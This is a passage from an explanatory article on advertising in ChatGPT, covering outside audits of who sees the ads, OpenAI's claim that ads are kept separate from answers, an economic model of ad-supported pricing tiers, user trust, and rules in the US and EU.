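Lists used to block web ads recognised only 4.5 per cent of the links. The researchers instead propose that every paid item carry a machine-readable tag naming the advertiser, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The app could then label the item for the user, whatever the model wrote. Dishonest operators might leave the tag off, but the app could catch some of them by looking for affiliate codes in the links. The provider could also remove tagged items before its model reads them, which would restore noninterference for ads that operators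 declare.

### What outsiders have found

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, is the most detailed outside study of who sees ChatGPT's ads. It used 91 simulated accounts representing different kinds of user. Lower-income users were more likely to see ads, most of which were for consumer goods, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Three of the researchers discussed the analysis for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

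A gap like this can arise even if nobody chooses to target poorer people, for example because they may ask about different things. The gap still matters for loyalty, because people who cannot afford an ad-free plan have less choice about seeing ads. But it does not show whether ads change the answers.

SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in ChatGPT in the United States and found ads on 25.94 per cent of them. Its earlier study had found ads on 29.45 per cent of commercial queries in Google's AI Mode, as Search Engine Land's *Study* reports. About one ChatGPT ad in seven was on the wrong topic, so the orchestrator does not reliably match ads to prompts.

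Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* examined the data that OpenAI's servers send to users' phones. The ad arrives in the same stream as the answer, but as a separate object with its own fields for the brand, text, image and link. One account received six different ads in six conversations, generally matched to the topic. For example, a conversation about planning a trip to Beijing produced an ad for Chinese food delivery.

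Each ad's link also contained an encrypted code that the advertiser's site could store for 30 days. Tracking software on the site used this code to report to OpenAI which products a visitor viewed. This is compatible with OpenAI's promise, which limits what advertisers learn about conversations but not what OpenAI learns about shopping.

The traffic shows that ChatGPT delivers ads separately from its answers, but it can't show what input the answering model received beforehand, because that step happens on OpenAI's servers.

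| OpenAI's claim | What outsiders can check | What they need OpenAI's help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ads are labelled and separate | The screen and the network traffic | Little |
| Advertisers do not see conversations | The reports and tracking data that advertisers receive | Whether OpenAI shares data in other ways |
| Ads avoid minors and sensitive topics | What test accounts see | How often the filters fail for real users |
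| Ads do not influence answers | Whether answers change when an advertiser starts or stops paying | What the answering model receives and how OpenAI trained it |

Self-service advertising lets outside auditors change who pays the provider of a live product, which they usually cannot do. A shop that agreed to help could advertise on ChatGPT on randomly chosen days, while an auditor asked ChatGPT the same shopping questions every day from new accounts. If ChatGPT's answers recommended the shop more often on days when the ads ran, and the shop had changed nothing else, payment would be the likely cause. The test would have the usual limits of a paired test, and it would not detect favoritism that OpenAI reserved for its largest advertisers.

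The engineering post is useful because it contains specific claims that an auditor or regulator could check against the code, but by itself it is only the company's description of its own system. Attestation could help show that the program answering users is the one an auditor inspected, and training records could show whether ad revenue affected the model's rewards.

### Free access and trust

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they let people who cannot pay use a good assistant. Benji Shomair, its head of monetisation, says the company's mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business". So far ads bring in only a billion dollars a year, or less than a dollar for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's reported goal is $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, which would be about $83 for each of those users. The company could reach it partly by attracting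 more users and advertisers, but it will also have a growing reason to weaken the separation between ads and answers.

Ji and colleagues analyse the trade-off with a mathematical model of a company that has no competitors and sells several plans. A better cheap plan brings in new customers but also tempts existing ones to leave the expensive plans. The company therefore values serving a consumer at less than she would pay:

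v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ)

Here θ is how much the consumer values quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. F(θ) is the share of consumers who value it no more than she does, and f(θ) measures how many consumers are near her on the scale. The subtracted fraction accounts for the revenue the company loses from people above her. If consumers are spread evenly over the scale, F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so v(θ) = 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below 0.5. A company that relied on subscriptions alone would then offer nothing useful to half of all consumers, even though those consumers would pay something.

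Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve some of these people, which supports OpenAI's argument. But ads also make the middle plans less useful, which leaves subscribers to the ad-free plan with a worse alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers better off overall than either a ban or no limit. Competition among real providers should limit the price increase for ad-free subscribers.

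In the model, a biased recommendation is a loss of quality that the benefits of free access may outweigh. Fiduciary law does not let an adviser make that trade without the client's informed consent. If the separation works, though, OpenAI can collect advertising revenue without biasing its advice, and much of the conflict between the two views disappears. Anyone who supports free access on economic grounds therefore also has a reason to check that the separation works.

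Those who distrust the arrangement can point to earlier promises. Google's founders warned in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers, but Google later became the largest such search engine. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011, and that data on up to 87 million people later reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. OpenAI's Samantha Jacobson says the company will protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue. She may mean it, but future managers under pressure from shareholders could decide otherwise.

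Distrust can also make the assistant less useful. In a survey of 1,000 American users cited by Ji and colleagues, 27 per cent said they would be less willing to use personalisation once an assistant carried ads. Someone who hides her debts from an assistant will get worse advice about them. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. Even if users still trust the assistant, that is weak evidence that its answers are impartial, because users often fail to notice commercial steering.

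### Rules on ads in chatbots

Existing rules mostly require providers to identify ads. The FTC expects disclosures to be clear and conspicuous. In the EU, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users that something is an ad, on whose behalf it appears and why they are seeing it. It is debatable which AI assistants count as online platforms. OpenAI is not initially offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

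US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to minors, but the bill would turn a policy that the company can change into a legal duty. The ban would not protect adults, but legislators could require companies whose assistants carry ads to keep advertisers' data away from the model that writes the answers, and to let an independent auditor check both the running system and the model's training.
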